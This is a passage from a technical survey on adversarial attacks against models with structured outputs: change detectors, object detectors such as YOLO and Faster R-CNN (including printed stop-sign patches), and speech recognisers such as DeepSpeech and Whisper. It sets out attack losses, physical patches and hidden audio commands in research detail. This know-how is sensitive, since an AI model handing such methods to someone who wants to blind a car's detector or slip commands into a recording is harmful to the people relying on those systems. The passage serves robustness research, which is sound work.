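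They also varied which loss the attack was designed to increase. The table shows the relative drop in F-score for each output, as a range over the six models.

| Loss attacked | Change map | Land cover | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 18–50% | 57–74% | 59–75% |
| Change map | 70–86% | 24–68% | 73–89% |
| Land cover and change map | 46–72% | 55–73% | 67–81% |
| Final output | 23–32% | 57–74% | 85–90% |
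| All three | 44–55% | 64–80% | 78–85% |

An attack on one output always damaged the others, but the most effective attack on the final output left most of the change map intact. On three of the four datasets, the models gave the wrong land cover, before or after the change, for more than 95% of the real changes they still detected. Having several outputs helps the attacker here. A changed pixel counts as correct in the final output only if both the change and the land cover are right, so the attacker needs to make only one of them wrong.

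For every model, the attack on all three losses did less damage to the final output than the attack on the final output alone. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar problem with multitask models, where a plain sum of losses gave a poor joint attack.

Damage also spread between the two dates. When Yu and colleagues altered only the earlier image, the final output for that date lost 84% to 91% of its F-score, and the output for the later date lost 30% to 59%. Altering only the later image had a similar effect in the other direction. Part of this spread occurs because both dates share one change map, so an attack that hides a change removes it from both outputs.

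Yu and colleagues warn against concluding that closer coupling makes a model easier to attack, because their six models differ in many other ways. Settling the question would require models that differ only in how they combine their outputs.

The perturbations rarely worked on other models. Attacks cut the final F-score by an average of 88% on the model they were made for, but only 4% on a different one. The largest drop from a transferred attack was 27%, between two models with the same type of encoder, the part that extracts features from images. Yu and colleagues used no method designed to improve transfer, and they do not regard the low figures as evidence of security against black-box attackers. Segmentation networks had also seemed safe from transferred attacks until researchers developed better attacks.

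## Object detectors: many candidate boxes and a filtering step

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Most detectors first produce far more boxes than there are objects, then filter out the duplicates. This filter has no useful gradient, which could in principle cause gradient masking, but in practice it has given detectors little protection because an attacker can target the boxes before they are filtered.

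### From candidate boxes to final detections

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe how YOLO v2, a fast detector for 80 classes of object, processes an image:

1. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all.
2. For each box, it gives four numbers for position and size, a confidence that the box contains any object, and a probability for each class.
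3. The detector multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability and discards the box if the result is below a threshold, such as 0.1.
4. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes around the same dog have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Non-maximum suppression keeps only the box that scored 0.9, so an attacker who computes gradients from the final output gets no information about the other two. If the attack lowers the top score to 0.05, the box that scored 0.8 takes its place and the detector still reports a dog. The attacker has to lower all three scores to hide the dog.

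Faster R-CNN, another common detector, works in two stages. First, a region proposal network picks out boxes that may contain an object of any kind, and non-maximum suppression removes some of them. A second stage then labels each remaining box and adjusts its coordinates. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes this design as much harder to attack than a classifier, because several proposals of different sizes may cover one object and the attacker has to fool them all.

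Detection transformers, such as DETR, do not use the filter. They predict a fixed number of boxes, and training matches each real object with exactly one of them. The model learns to mark the rest as empty, so it produces few duplicates.

All these detectors train on a loss that sums classification and localisation terms over the boxes. This loss does not depend on the final filter, so an attacker can follow its gradient as easily as a segmentation network's.

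### What counts as an error

A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong label or put its box in the wrong place. The usual measure, mean average precision (mAP), reflects all four kinds of error. For each class, average precision is the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found), plotted as detections are added from most to least confident. mAP is the mean of these areas over the classes.

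A detection is correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union (IoU) with the real object's box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, a box of the right size that is shifted sideways fails if the shift exceeds a third of its width. Researchers using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, usually average results over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. At 0.95, a box fails if it is shifted by 3% of its width.

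A fall in mAP can therefore overstate the harm. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that an attack on a self-driving car's detector has failed if the detector still finds the object but draws the box badly. But misplaced boxes do not seem to explain most of the damage. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) sorted the errors of three detectors under attack and found mainly missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

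### Attacking the boxes before the filter

In 2017, the same year as Houdini, Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked detectors with a plain sum of classification scores. They called the method Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It gives every candidate box tₙ a randomly chosen wrong label l′ₙ in place of its correct label lₙ, and minimises

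L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ, tₙ) − f(l′ₙ, tₙ) ]

where f(l, t) is the model's raw score for label l on box t. At each step, the sum includes only the boxes that the model still labels correctly. The attack therefore spends no effort on boxes that are already wrong, which is also the advantage of the logit-margin loss.

The difficulty was choosing which boxes to attack. Faster R-CNN normally passes about 300 proposals per image to its second stage. When Xie and colleagues attacked only these, the region proposal network produced a different set for the altered image, and the second stage could still label some of the new boxes correctly. They therefore raised the first filter's overlap limit from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 proposals, and attacked those that overlapped a real object and had a score above 0.1 for its class. With so many boxes, almost any new proposal lay within a few pixels of one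 that the attack had already caused to be misclassified, and was usually misclassified too.

On 4,952 test images from Pascal VOC, DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN built on the VGG network from 69.14% to 5.92%. Three other versions of the detector fell to between 1.95% and 3.61%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation for the VGG detector, mAP was still 68.68%, so the damage came from the noise's pattern, not its amount.

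Xie and colleagues concluded that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, and suggested that this was because detectors have many more possible boxes. Their results for VGG suggest the opposite. Attacking the detector took an average of 41 steps and a perturbation of 0.0015 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while attacking a segmentation network built on VGG took 54 steps and 0.0029. The two attacks used different test images and different measures of success, so this doesn't prove that detectors are easier to attack. But having many candidate boxes for one object may not make the attack much harder, because the boxes share most of their pixels and features, and a change that makes the detector misclassify one box tends to make it misclassify neighbouring boxes too.

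The perturbations transferred well only between similar networks. Sharing a backbone, the main network that extracts features from the image, mattered more than sharing a task. Perturbations made on a detector with the smaller ZFNet backbone cut the mAP of another ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.07% to 22.15%, but cut the VGG detector's mAP only from 69.14% to 66.01%. In a separate test on 687 images, perturbations from the VGG segmentation network cut the VGG detector's mAP from 68.88% to 56.33%, while those from the ZFNet detector cut it only to 66.63%.

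### The stop-sign dispute

Meanwhile, researchers were arguing over whether a printed object could fool a detector. Evtimov and colleagues had covered some stop signs with posters and put stickers on others, and two road-sign classifiers mislabelled them. The team had cropped each photograph around the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifiers did not have to find the sign.

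In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. A close crop always shows the sign at the same size and in the same place. A detector's boxes are rarely so exact, so the pattern would have to work at many positions within the box. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings. And because the detector processes the sign at a higher resolution, an attacker may have to change more pixels.

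These are plausible reasons why attacking a detector is harder, but the experiment tested none of them separately. Nobody had optimised the signs against YOLO or Faster R-CNN, and the two classifiers had different designs and training data from the detectors. The signs might also have failed on another classifier. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

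That soon changed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), from the same group, followed two months later. In 2018, Eykholt and Evtimov's group attacked YOLO v2 directly. Their loss was the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of the 1,805 candidate boxes:

J = max over all cells s and boxes b of P(stop sign | s, b)

Once the highest stop-sign score among the candidate boxes is below the detection threshold, no stop-sign box is left for non-maximum suppression to keep. The loss depends only on the highest-scoring box at each step, but when another box becomes the highest-scoring one, the attack starts lowering that box's score instead.

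Eykholt and colleagues also confirmed part of Lu's explanation, as their early patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which each detector missed the printed sign. They optimised the signs only on YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results show how well the attack transfers to another detector.

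| Sign | Setting | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Poster | Outdoors | 72.5 | 40.2 |
| Stickers | Indoors | 85.0 | 58.9 |
| Stickers | Outdoors | 63.5 | 18.9 |

The transfer figures look high partly because this version of Faster R-CNN discarded any detection with less than 80% confidence, so a sign it recognised with 70% confidence would count as missed.

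In ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, which filters candidate boxes between its two stages. At each step of the attack, they ran the region proposal network to get a new set of boxes, treated the boxes that survived the filter as fixed, and computed the gradient of the average classification loss over them. This ignores how the perturbation affects the choice of boxes, but they found the approximation good enough. They also varied the sign's size, angle and background during optimisation.

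The researchers photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and counted any detection with at least 30% confidence. One sign was designed to make the detector report a person. It did so in 87% of the photographs, and in 93% the detector's main label for the sign was not "stop sign". In a test from a moving car, the detector recognised this sign correctly in one of 405 frames, but detected an ordinary stop sign next to it in every frame.

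A sign optimised only to avoid being seen as a stop sign did worse indoors, succeeding 73% of the time. Any sign that is mistaken for a person also succeeds as an untargeted attack, so the lower rate reflects a weakness in the optimisation rather than a limit set by the detector.

The ShapeShifter signs transferred badly to other detectors. Six of the seven tested still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted version. If Chen and colleagues had tested only those six, they would have seen the attack fail, as Lu and colleagues did in 2017. The earlier failure was therefore a failure to transfer, and white-box attacks on the detectors succeeded within a year.

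But the successful signs were conspicuous. When Chen and colleagues made the "person" pattern less conspicuous, its success rate fell from 87% to 13%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticized the earlier signs by Evtimov and colleagues on the grounds that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down would be easier. These experiments show that a detector's search for boxes does not stop a determined attacker. They can't show whether fooling a detector takes a larger change than fooling a classifier, because neither study attacked a classifier under the same conditions.

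### Conflict between labels and positions

A detector has to get both the label and the position right, and the gradients for these two goals may point in different directions. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared these gradients in SSD, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single stage. They differed in size and only partly agreed in direction.

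The conflict did not protect the detector. With a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD, attacking the classification loss alone reduced mAP from 72.1% to 1.5%, and attacking the localisation loss alone reduced it to 0.0%. As with semantic change detectors, an attacker needs to spoil only one of the two parts, but attacking either loss harmed both. Zhang and Wang measured this effect before non-maximum suppression and attributed it to the layers that the two tasks share. The filter also links the two parts, because it uses the class scores to decide which boxes to keep.

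Zhang and Wang found that the conflict mattered more to the defender. A detector adversarially trained on the combined loss scored 38.7% mAP on clean images and 18.3% under the classification attack. They then made two adversarial versions of each training image, one for each loss, and trained on the version that raised the combined loss more. The scores rose to 48.0% and 29.1%. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that training on attacks against the combined loss worked no better than training on attacks against classification alone.

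Later tests cast doubt on this advantage. Li and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on SSD, starting from a detector already trained on clean images, and used PGD with smaller steps for the evaluation. Under the classification attack, Zhang and Wang's method kept an average precision of 19.6% and ordinary training on the combined loss kept 20.7%. (Li and colleagues report AP50, the average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.)

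They also retested *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), which had reported a score of 41.5% under a classification attack with the same budget. The original evaluation used steps as large as the whole budget, so each step could only move a pixel to the edge of its permitted range or back again. With steps a quarter as large, the score fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of a detector with no defence. As with segmentation and pose estimation, the model had looked robust because the attack was weak.

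### The same backbone with different outputs

A controlled comparison needs models that share a backbone and differ in what they predict. Li and colleagues came close with three detectors built on ResNet-50: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and the detection transformer DN-DETR. The table shows AP50 on COCO before and after a classification attack with a budget of 4/255 and 20 steps. The "robust" versions started from a backbone trained on adversarial ImageNet images and were then adversarially trained as detectors.

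| Detector | Removes duplicates with a filter | Normal training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 62.2 / 0.1 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | Yes | 60.9 / 1.4 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | No | 61.9 / 0.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

Without a defence, every detector fails almost completely, whether or not it uses non-maximum suppression. With robust training, the three detectors' scores under attack differ by only 2.5 points, and DN-DETR, the one without this filter, does slightly better than the other two. This suggests that the filter doesn't make a detector harder to attack.

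The backbone made a larger difference, and much of a detector's robustness seems to come from the classifier it was built on. Li and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size. When both were adversarially trained as ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt-T kept 48.8% accuracy under attack and ResNet-50 kept 36.4%. In the detectors, ConvNeXt-T raised AP50 under attack from 25.5% to 32.4% for Faster R-CNN, from 25.2% to 31.7% for FCOS and from 27.7% to 32.0% for DN-DETR. Starting from a robust classifier also helped more than adversarial training of the detector alone, which left Faster R-CNN with 18.6%.

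The classifier chooses one of 1,000 labels for a photograph of a single main object, while the detector also has to find small and partly hidden objects. Even without an attack, the robust Faster R-CNN scored only 49.3%. The detector's lower score under attack, 25.5% compared with the classifier's 36.4%, therefore doesn't show that detectors are easier to attack.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that a backbone's robustness in ImageNet classification did not reliably predict its robustness in detection. It compared backbones trained on unlabelled images with one trained on labelled images, and reused each for several tasks. One backbone, VICReg, did unexpectedly badly as a detector when its weights were frozen. On INRIA Person, a set of photographs of pedestrians, attacks reduced detection scores by 72% for the best backbone and 89%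 for the one trained on labels. On COCO, the reductions ranged from 50% to 67%. The paper concludes that the design of the whole model matters more than the backbone, which is nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' conclusion. This may be because Li and colleagues used adversarially trained backbones, which gave the classifiers much more robustness to pass on to detectors.

### From classifiers to detectors

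Several studies have made adversarial images using a classifier and then tested them on a detector. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), such images had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet. The paper attributes this to detectors in effect cropping and rescaling each object before labelling it, since cropping had made the perturbations ineffective in an earlier test. But one of the images, which fooled a ResNet-50 classifier, also failed to fool a VGG classifier. If the same images transfer poorly between classifiers, their poor transfer to a detector is weak evidence that models with structured outputs are harder to attack.

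*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) is more useful because it tested both classifiers and a detector. It rotated and moved 3D models of familiar objects until the classifier Inception-v3 mislabelled them. The resulting images also fooled two other classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with median error rates above 99%. The detector YOLOv3 got 75.5% of them wrong. That is clearly better, but YOLOv3 had different training data, and the comparison covered only the 13 object types that appear in both datasets. The images showed objects in strange positions, such as a vehicle on its side, so the result may not hold for small changes to pixels.

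A shared backbone does not guarantee transfer either. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) used four classifiers to make perturbations and tested them on YOLOv3 and on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. All four sets fooled the detectors to some extent. But in one version of the attack, the images made on the ResNet-50 classifier were less effective against the detectors than those made on the other three. This may be because detector training changes the backbone's weights.

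Attacks can also transfer from detectors to classifiers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) took printed patches designed to fool convolutional detectors and tested them on transformer-based classifiers, which proved vulnerable. It did not compare the patches with non-adversarial ones, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the picture.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The largest benchmark so far is the detection half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (May 2025), which ran 4,087 evaluations on 61 detectors. It measured each detector's worst mAP under two iterative attacks, PGD and a close relative. Detectors have become more accurate over the years, but their robustness has not improved as much, and accuracy on clean images was at most weakly linked to robustness. Transformer backbones were only marginally more robust than convolutional ones, and larger models only moderately more robust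 than smaller ones. To give every model the same test, the benchmark left out attacks designed for particular detectors, so these scores too are only upper limits on robustness.

*Corrupting Attention* (August 2026) presents one such specialised attack. Detection transformers use attention weights to decide how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. The attack makes these weights collapse without using the loss for labels or boxes. It reduced the mAP of a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1% to 0.97%, about a quarter of the mAP left by an earlier attack with the same budget and number of steps. An attacker can therefore bypass the structured output and target the features used to produce it.

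Even a generic attack can be enough. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) ran ten steps of ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255 on 500 COCO images. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) generated adversarial images on YOLOv8x, a large detector, and tested them on other detectors. The table gives mAP in per cent. The studies used different attacks and budgets, so only the before-and-after difference within each row is meaningful.

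| Study | Detector tested | Access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrupting Attention* | DETR, ResNet-50 | White-box | 42.1 | 0.97 |
| *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* | R-CNN, ResNet-50 | White-box | 33.51 | 0.02 |
| *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* | R-CNN, MobileNet | Transfer | 53.74 | 45.03 |
| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* | YOLOv8s | Transfer | 33.26 | 2.93 |
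| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* | Swin-T | Transfer | 32.47 | 8.57 |

White-box attacks remove almost all of a detector's accuracy, as they do with undefended classifiers. Results vary much more when attacks are transferred between models. Transfer was almost complete between two sizes of YOLOv8 and still strong against Swin-T, which has a transformer backbone, but weak between ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

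Printed patches have also improved since the stop signs of 2018. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested patches on seven detectors in April 2026. Patches optimised on YOLOv9 lowered its mAP to 6.95% on INRIA Person, and patches optimised on a small version of YOLOv3 lowered its mAP to 0.40% on COCO. In the paper's examples, the boxes around people wearing the patches disappear.

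## Speech recognisers: summing over alignments

Cheng and colleagues attributed the robustness of text models to discrete input and an almost unlimited number of possible outputs. Speech recognisers have only the second property. Their output is text of no fixed length, but their input is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 per second of recording, and an attacker can change each one slightly, as with the pixels of an image. If sequence output were enough to make a model hard to attack, speech recognisers should be hard to attack too.

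### How connectionist temporal classification works

Training data for a recogniser usually pairs each recording with a transcript, but doesn't show when the speaker said each letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced a loss that doesn't need this information. Many recognisers use it, including DeepSpeech, which divides audio into 50 frames per second. For each frame, DeepSpeech gives a probability to every letter, the space and an extra symbol called the blank.

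An alignment chooses one symbol for each frame. To turn an alignment into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, "hheel–lloo" becomes "hello". Without the blank, the two l's would merge and the text would be "helo". Many alignments produce the same text, and the probability of a text y is the sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ_π p₁(π₁ | x) · p₂(π₂ | x) · … · p_T(π_T | x)

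where π runs over the alignments that collapse to y, and T is the number of frames. The CTC loss is −log p(y | x).

Suppose a recording has three frames, the target text is "ab", and the network gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Five alignments collapse to "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. Their probabilities are 0.108, 0.108, 0.132, 0.144 and 0.027, which add up to 0.519. The loss is therefore 0.66.

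Listing every alignment soon becomes impossible. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) puts the number at about 10⁴⁰ for 100 frames and 50 characters. A dynamic programme avoids this by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text after the same number of frames. In the example, the alignments that can still produce "ab" after two frames fall into three groups. Those ending in a have a total probability of 0.30, those ending in a blank after a have 0.32, and those that have already reached b have 0.24. A b in the third frame completes all three groups and contributes 0.86 × 0.45 = 0.387. A blank completes only the last group and contributes 0.24 × 0.55 = 0.132. The total is again 0.519. For 100 frames and 50 characters, the method takes about 10,000 such updates.

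Each update only adds and multiplies, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient of the loss even though it sums over alignments. For example, if the attacker shifts 0.01 of probability from the blank to b in the third frame, the probability of "ab" rises by 0.01 × (0.86 − 0.24), or 0.0062.

A greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame. Here that gives "a––", and so the text "a", even though "ab" has more than half of the total probability. A loss below ln 2 therefore doesn't guarantee that a greedy decoder will return the target. Beam search keeps several partial texts and adds up the probabilities of each one's alignments, so it is more likely to find the most probable text but takes more computation.

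### Any sentence from any recording

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech with this gradient. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random as targets for each. Every attack made the model output its target transcript exactly.

The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the CTC loss for the target, while keeping the perturbation's peak below a limit. Each time it succeeds, it lowers the limit and continues, for up to 5,000 steps. Producing one example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

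Carlini and Wagner measured distortion in decibels (dB), comparing the perturbation's peak with the recording's. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high as the recording's, and at −40 dB a hundredth. They compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

| Goal | Mean distortion | Peak relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
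| Chosen sentence, margin loss, greedy decoder only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, or about 1% larger, but multiplied the number of possible texts by 27 (26 letters and the space). The size of the output space is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reach one particular output.

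This increase in perturbation size is roughly in line with the linear example given earlier. If the outputs have orthogonal gradients, doubling their number makes the perturbation √2 times larger, which is 3 dB. Going from 20 to 40 characters increased it by about 2 dB. The comparison is only approximate because the example uses the L2 norm and Carlini and Wagner used the peak. They also found that longer recordings were easier to attack, which roughly offset the added difficulty of longer targets, although they could not establish the offset with statistical significance.

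DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per frame, which limits it to fifty characters per second. At that rate, every frame has to produce a particular character, with no room for blanks or repeats. Silence, at the other extreme, was the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner suggest that this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can silence sounds the target does not need, whereas a short recording forces the attacker to create new ones.

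Minimising the CTC loss, like minimising summed cross-entropy in segmentation attacks, continues to optimise outputs where the attacker has already succeeded. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner first found an adversarial example with the CTC loss and read off its alignment. They then held that alignment fixed and applied the logit-margin loss to each frame, with larger weights for characters that were harder to produce. For the alignment "a–b" in the three-frame example, only the third frame would still contribute to the loss, because the right symbol already scores highest in the other two.

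This made the perturbations 7 dB quieter, or a little less than half the size. But the improved examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder. Beam search often returned text that was closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly.

Cisse and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that speech was much harder to target than vision. The two groups attacked different recognisers, but both recognisers used CTC. Carlini and Wagner succeeded with the ordinary CTC loss, so the sequence output is unlikely to have stopped the earlier attack.

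### What did differ from images

Single-step targeted attacks failed. When Carlini and Wagner moved a recording in the direction given by FGSM, the CTC loss for the target fell at first but soon levelled off. In their example, the recogniser returned the target only once the loss fell below about 10, and only the iterative attack reduced it that much. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, though with more distortion than an iterative attack.

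They attribute the failure to how DeepSpeech processes its input. DeepSpeech first summarises the frequencies in each frame of sound, then passes this summary through many steps of a recurrent network, and both stages are strongly non-linear. A keyword classifier with the same two stages might resist FGSM just as well, but they did not test one.

The perturbations were also fragile. Random noise too faint to affect the transcript of a normal recording was enough to destroy the adversarial transcript. Carlini and Wagner made examples that survived such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, and others that survived MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder. MP3 compression has no useful gradient, so they computed the gradient as if the compression left the sound unchanged, much as Athalye and colleagues did to break thermometer encoding. None of their examples worked when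 played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone.

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made progress on this by passing the sound through a room simulator during optimisation. In a digital test, they also made DeepSpeech return "open the door" for all 100 recordings. Shaping the noise to suit human hearing made it louder, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but an automatic score of sound quality improved from 3.3 to 4.0 out of 4.5. A limit in decibels is therefore a poor measure of what a listener would notice.

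### Recognisers that write one token at a time

CTC treats the frames' symbols as independent once the network has processed the audio. Attention-based recognisers instead write one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked one such model, Lingvo, using its ordinary cross-entropy loss. They paired 1,000 recordings with 1,000 other sentences of similar length as targets, and the attack made Lingvo produce the exact target every time. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error.

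Qin and colleagues also hid the noise better than Carlini and Wagner had. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear, so they first found a small perturbation that worked and then adjusted it to stay below the masking threshold, the level at which the recording would drown it out. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had used the same principle on an older type of recogniser, and also optimised how the target text lined up with the audio. In Qin and colleagues' listening tests, people reported noise in 19% of the original recordings, 23% of those altered by the new attack and 66% of those altered by Carlini and Wagner's.

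These quiet examples were just as fragile, and none worked in simulated rooms. Optimising over many random rooms raised the success rate to more than 60%, but every listener noticed noise in the results. Qin and colleagues point out that image attacks have a similar problem, since those that work on a photographed print need more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones. The fragility therefore seems to come from the physical channel at least as much as from the sequence output.

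Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, also writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked every size of Whisper in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. The table shows some of their results in per cent. The white noise is as loud as the speech. The untargeted perturbation has a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, so its L2 norm is a hundredth of the recording's.

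| Model | Word error rate, clean | With white noise | Under untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 100 |
| Whisper base, English only | 3.0 | 64.7 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Whisper medium, English only | 1.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 76.5 |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 52.9 |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 82.4 |

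Whisper is much more robust to white noise than SpeechBrain's model, which had far less training data. But the Whisper model closest in size to SpeechBrain's did no better under the untargeted attack. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) likewise treats resistance to ordinary noise and resistance to deliberate attacks as separate properties.

The targeted results are less certain because Olivier and Raj used only 17 recordings and one target sentence, so 52.9% and 82.4% represent nine and fourteen successes. The word-by-word output did create an obstacle, as they found that the standard attack struggled because the first token was especially hard to change. A small change to the attacker's loss, doubling that token's weight, largely removed the obstacle and produced the results in the table.

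Multilingual versions of Whisper also contain an ordinary classifier, which identifies the language before transcription begins. Olivier and Raj attacked only this classifier, using 30 steps and an even quieter perturbation (45 dB). On Armenian and Lithuanian recordings, the medium model's word error rate rose above 100%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. The attack was weaker for languages with more training data, such as Italian. A structured model can thus be easy to attack because the rest of its output depends on a single label from one component.

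### Why targeted examples rarely transfer

Speech recognisers do have a clear advantage when the attacker has to work on a substitute model. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) notes that attacks on speech recognisers are rarely claimed to transfer, and that targeted examples had failed to transfer even between DeepSpeech 2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. *SoK* (2020) designed an easier test, in which the target was the recogniser's second- or third-ranked transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", one such target was "Mary belittled a lamb".

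In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, investigated why adversarial examples rarely transfer between speech recognisers. With the full DeepSpeech model, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built small recognisers with about 250,000 weights that transcribed single spoken digits from one to nine. They trained five copies, made targeted examples on each, and counted how often the other copies returned the same target. Then they changed one part of the design at a time and repeated the test.

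| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| Learned layers instead of the fixed frequency summary | 60% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

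The second row is close to an ideal comparison of a structured model with a classifier, since the recordings, the attack and almost all of the network stay the same. The sequence output cut transfer by more than half. But the recurrent layer had nearly as large an effect, and classifiers can have one too.

If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer 0.42⁴ or 3% of the time, which is close to the four-digit result. The attacker's goal is more demanding because one wrong digit makes the whole attack fail. The experiment also doesn't show that the sequence models resist a white-box attacker, because Abdullah and colleagues kept only examples that the original model transcribed as the target with more than 99% confidence.

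Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested how the attacker's goal affects transfer. They started with a CIFAR-10 classifier and varied how many of its top-ranked labels the attacker specified, in order. When the attacker specified only the top label, over 30% of attacks transferred. As the number of specified labels grew, transfer fell towards the 10% expected by chance, while white-box success stayed above 95%. They then attacked speech recognisers with an easier target, adding the word "But" at the start of the transcript. These attacks transferred 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for whole sentences in earlier work. Poor transfer therefore seems to depend largely on how precisely the attacker specifies the output, and a classifier gains the same protection when the attacker specifies its output as precisely.

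Even attacks that target a whole sentence transfer between some recognisers. Olivier and colleagues made 85 targeted examples using Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two models that learn from unlabelled speech before they learn to transcribe. Six other models trained this way on similar recordings produced the target with a word-level accuracy of 50% to 81% (one minus the word error rate against the target). Four models not trained this way scored below 8%, although the same examples still caused word error rates of 63% to 91% against the correct transcript. Olivier and colleagues suggest that learning from unlabelled speech leads different models to rely on the same features.

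Targeted attacks succeeded 8 to 17 percentage points more often when the decoder included a language model, which favours likely English sentences. Scoring words jointly helped the attacker here because the targets were ordinary English, so the language model corrected mistakes in the attacker's sentence as it would in any other.

Some researchers dispute that transfer is inherently poor. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that earlier examples had fitted DeepSpeech too closely. After making the perturbations more robust, it got five of ten commands to transfer to other recognisers with moderate noise.

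### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

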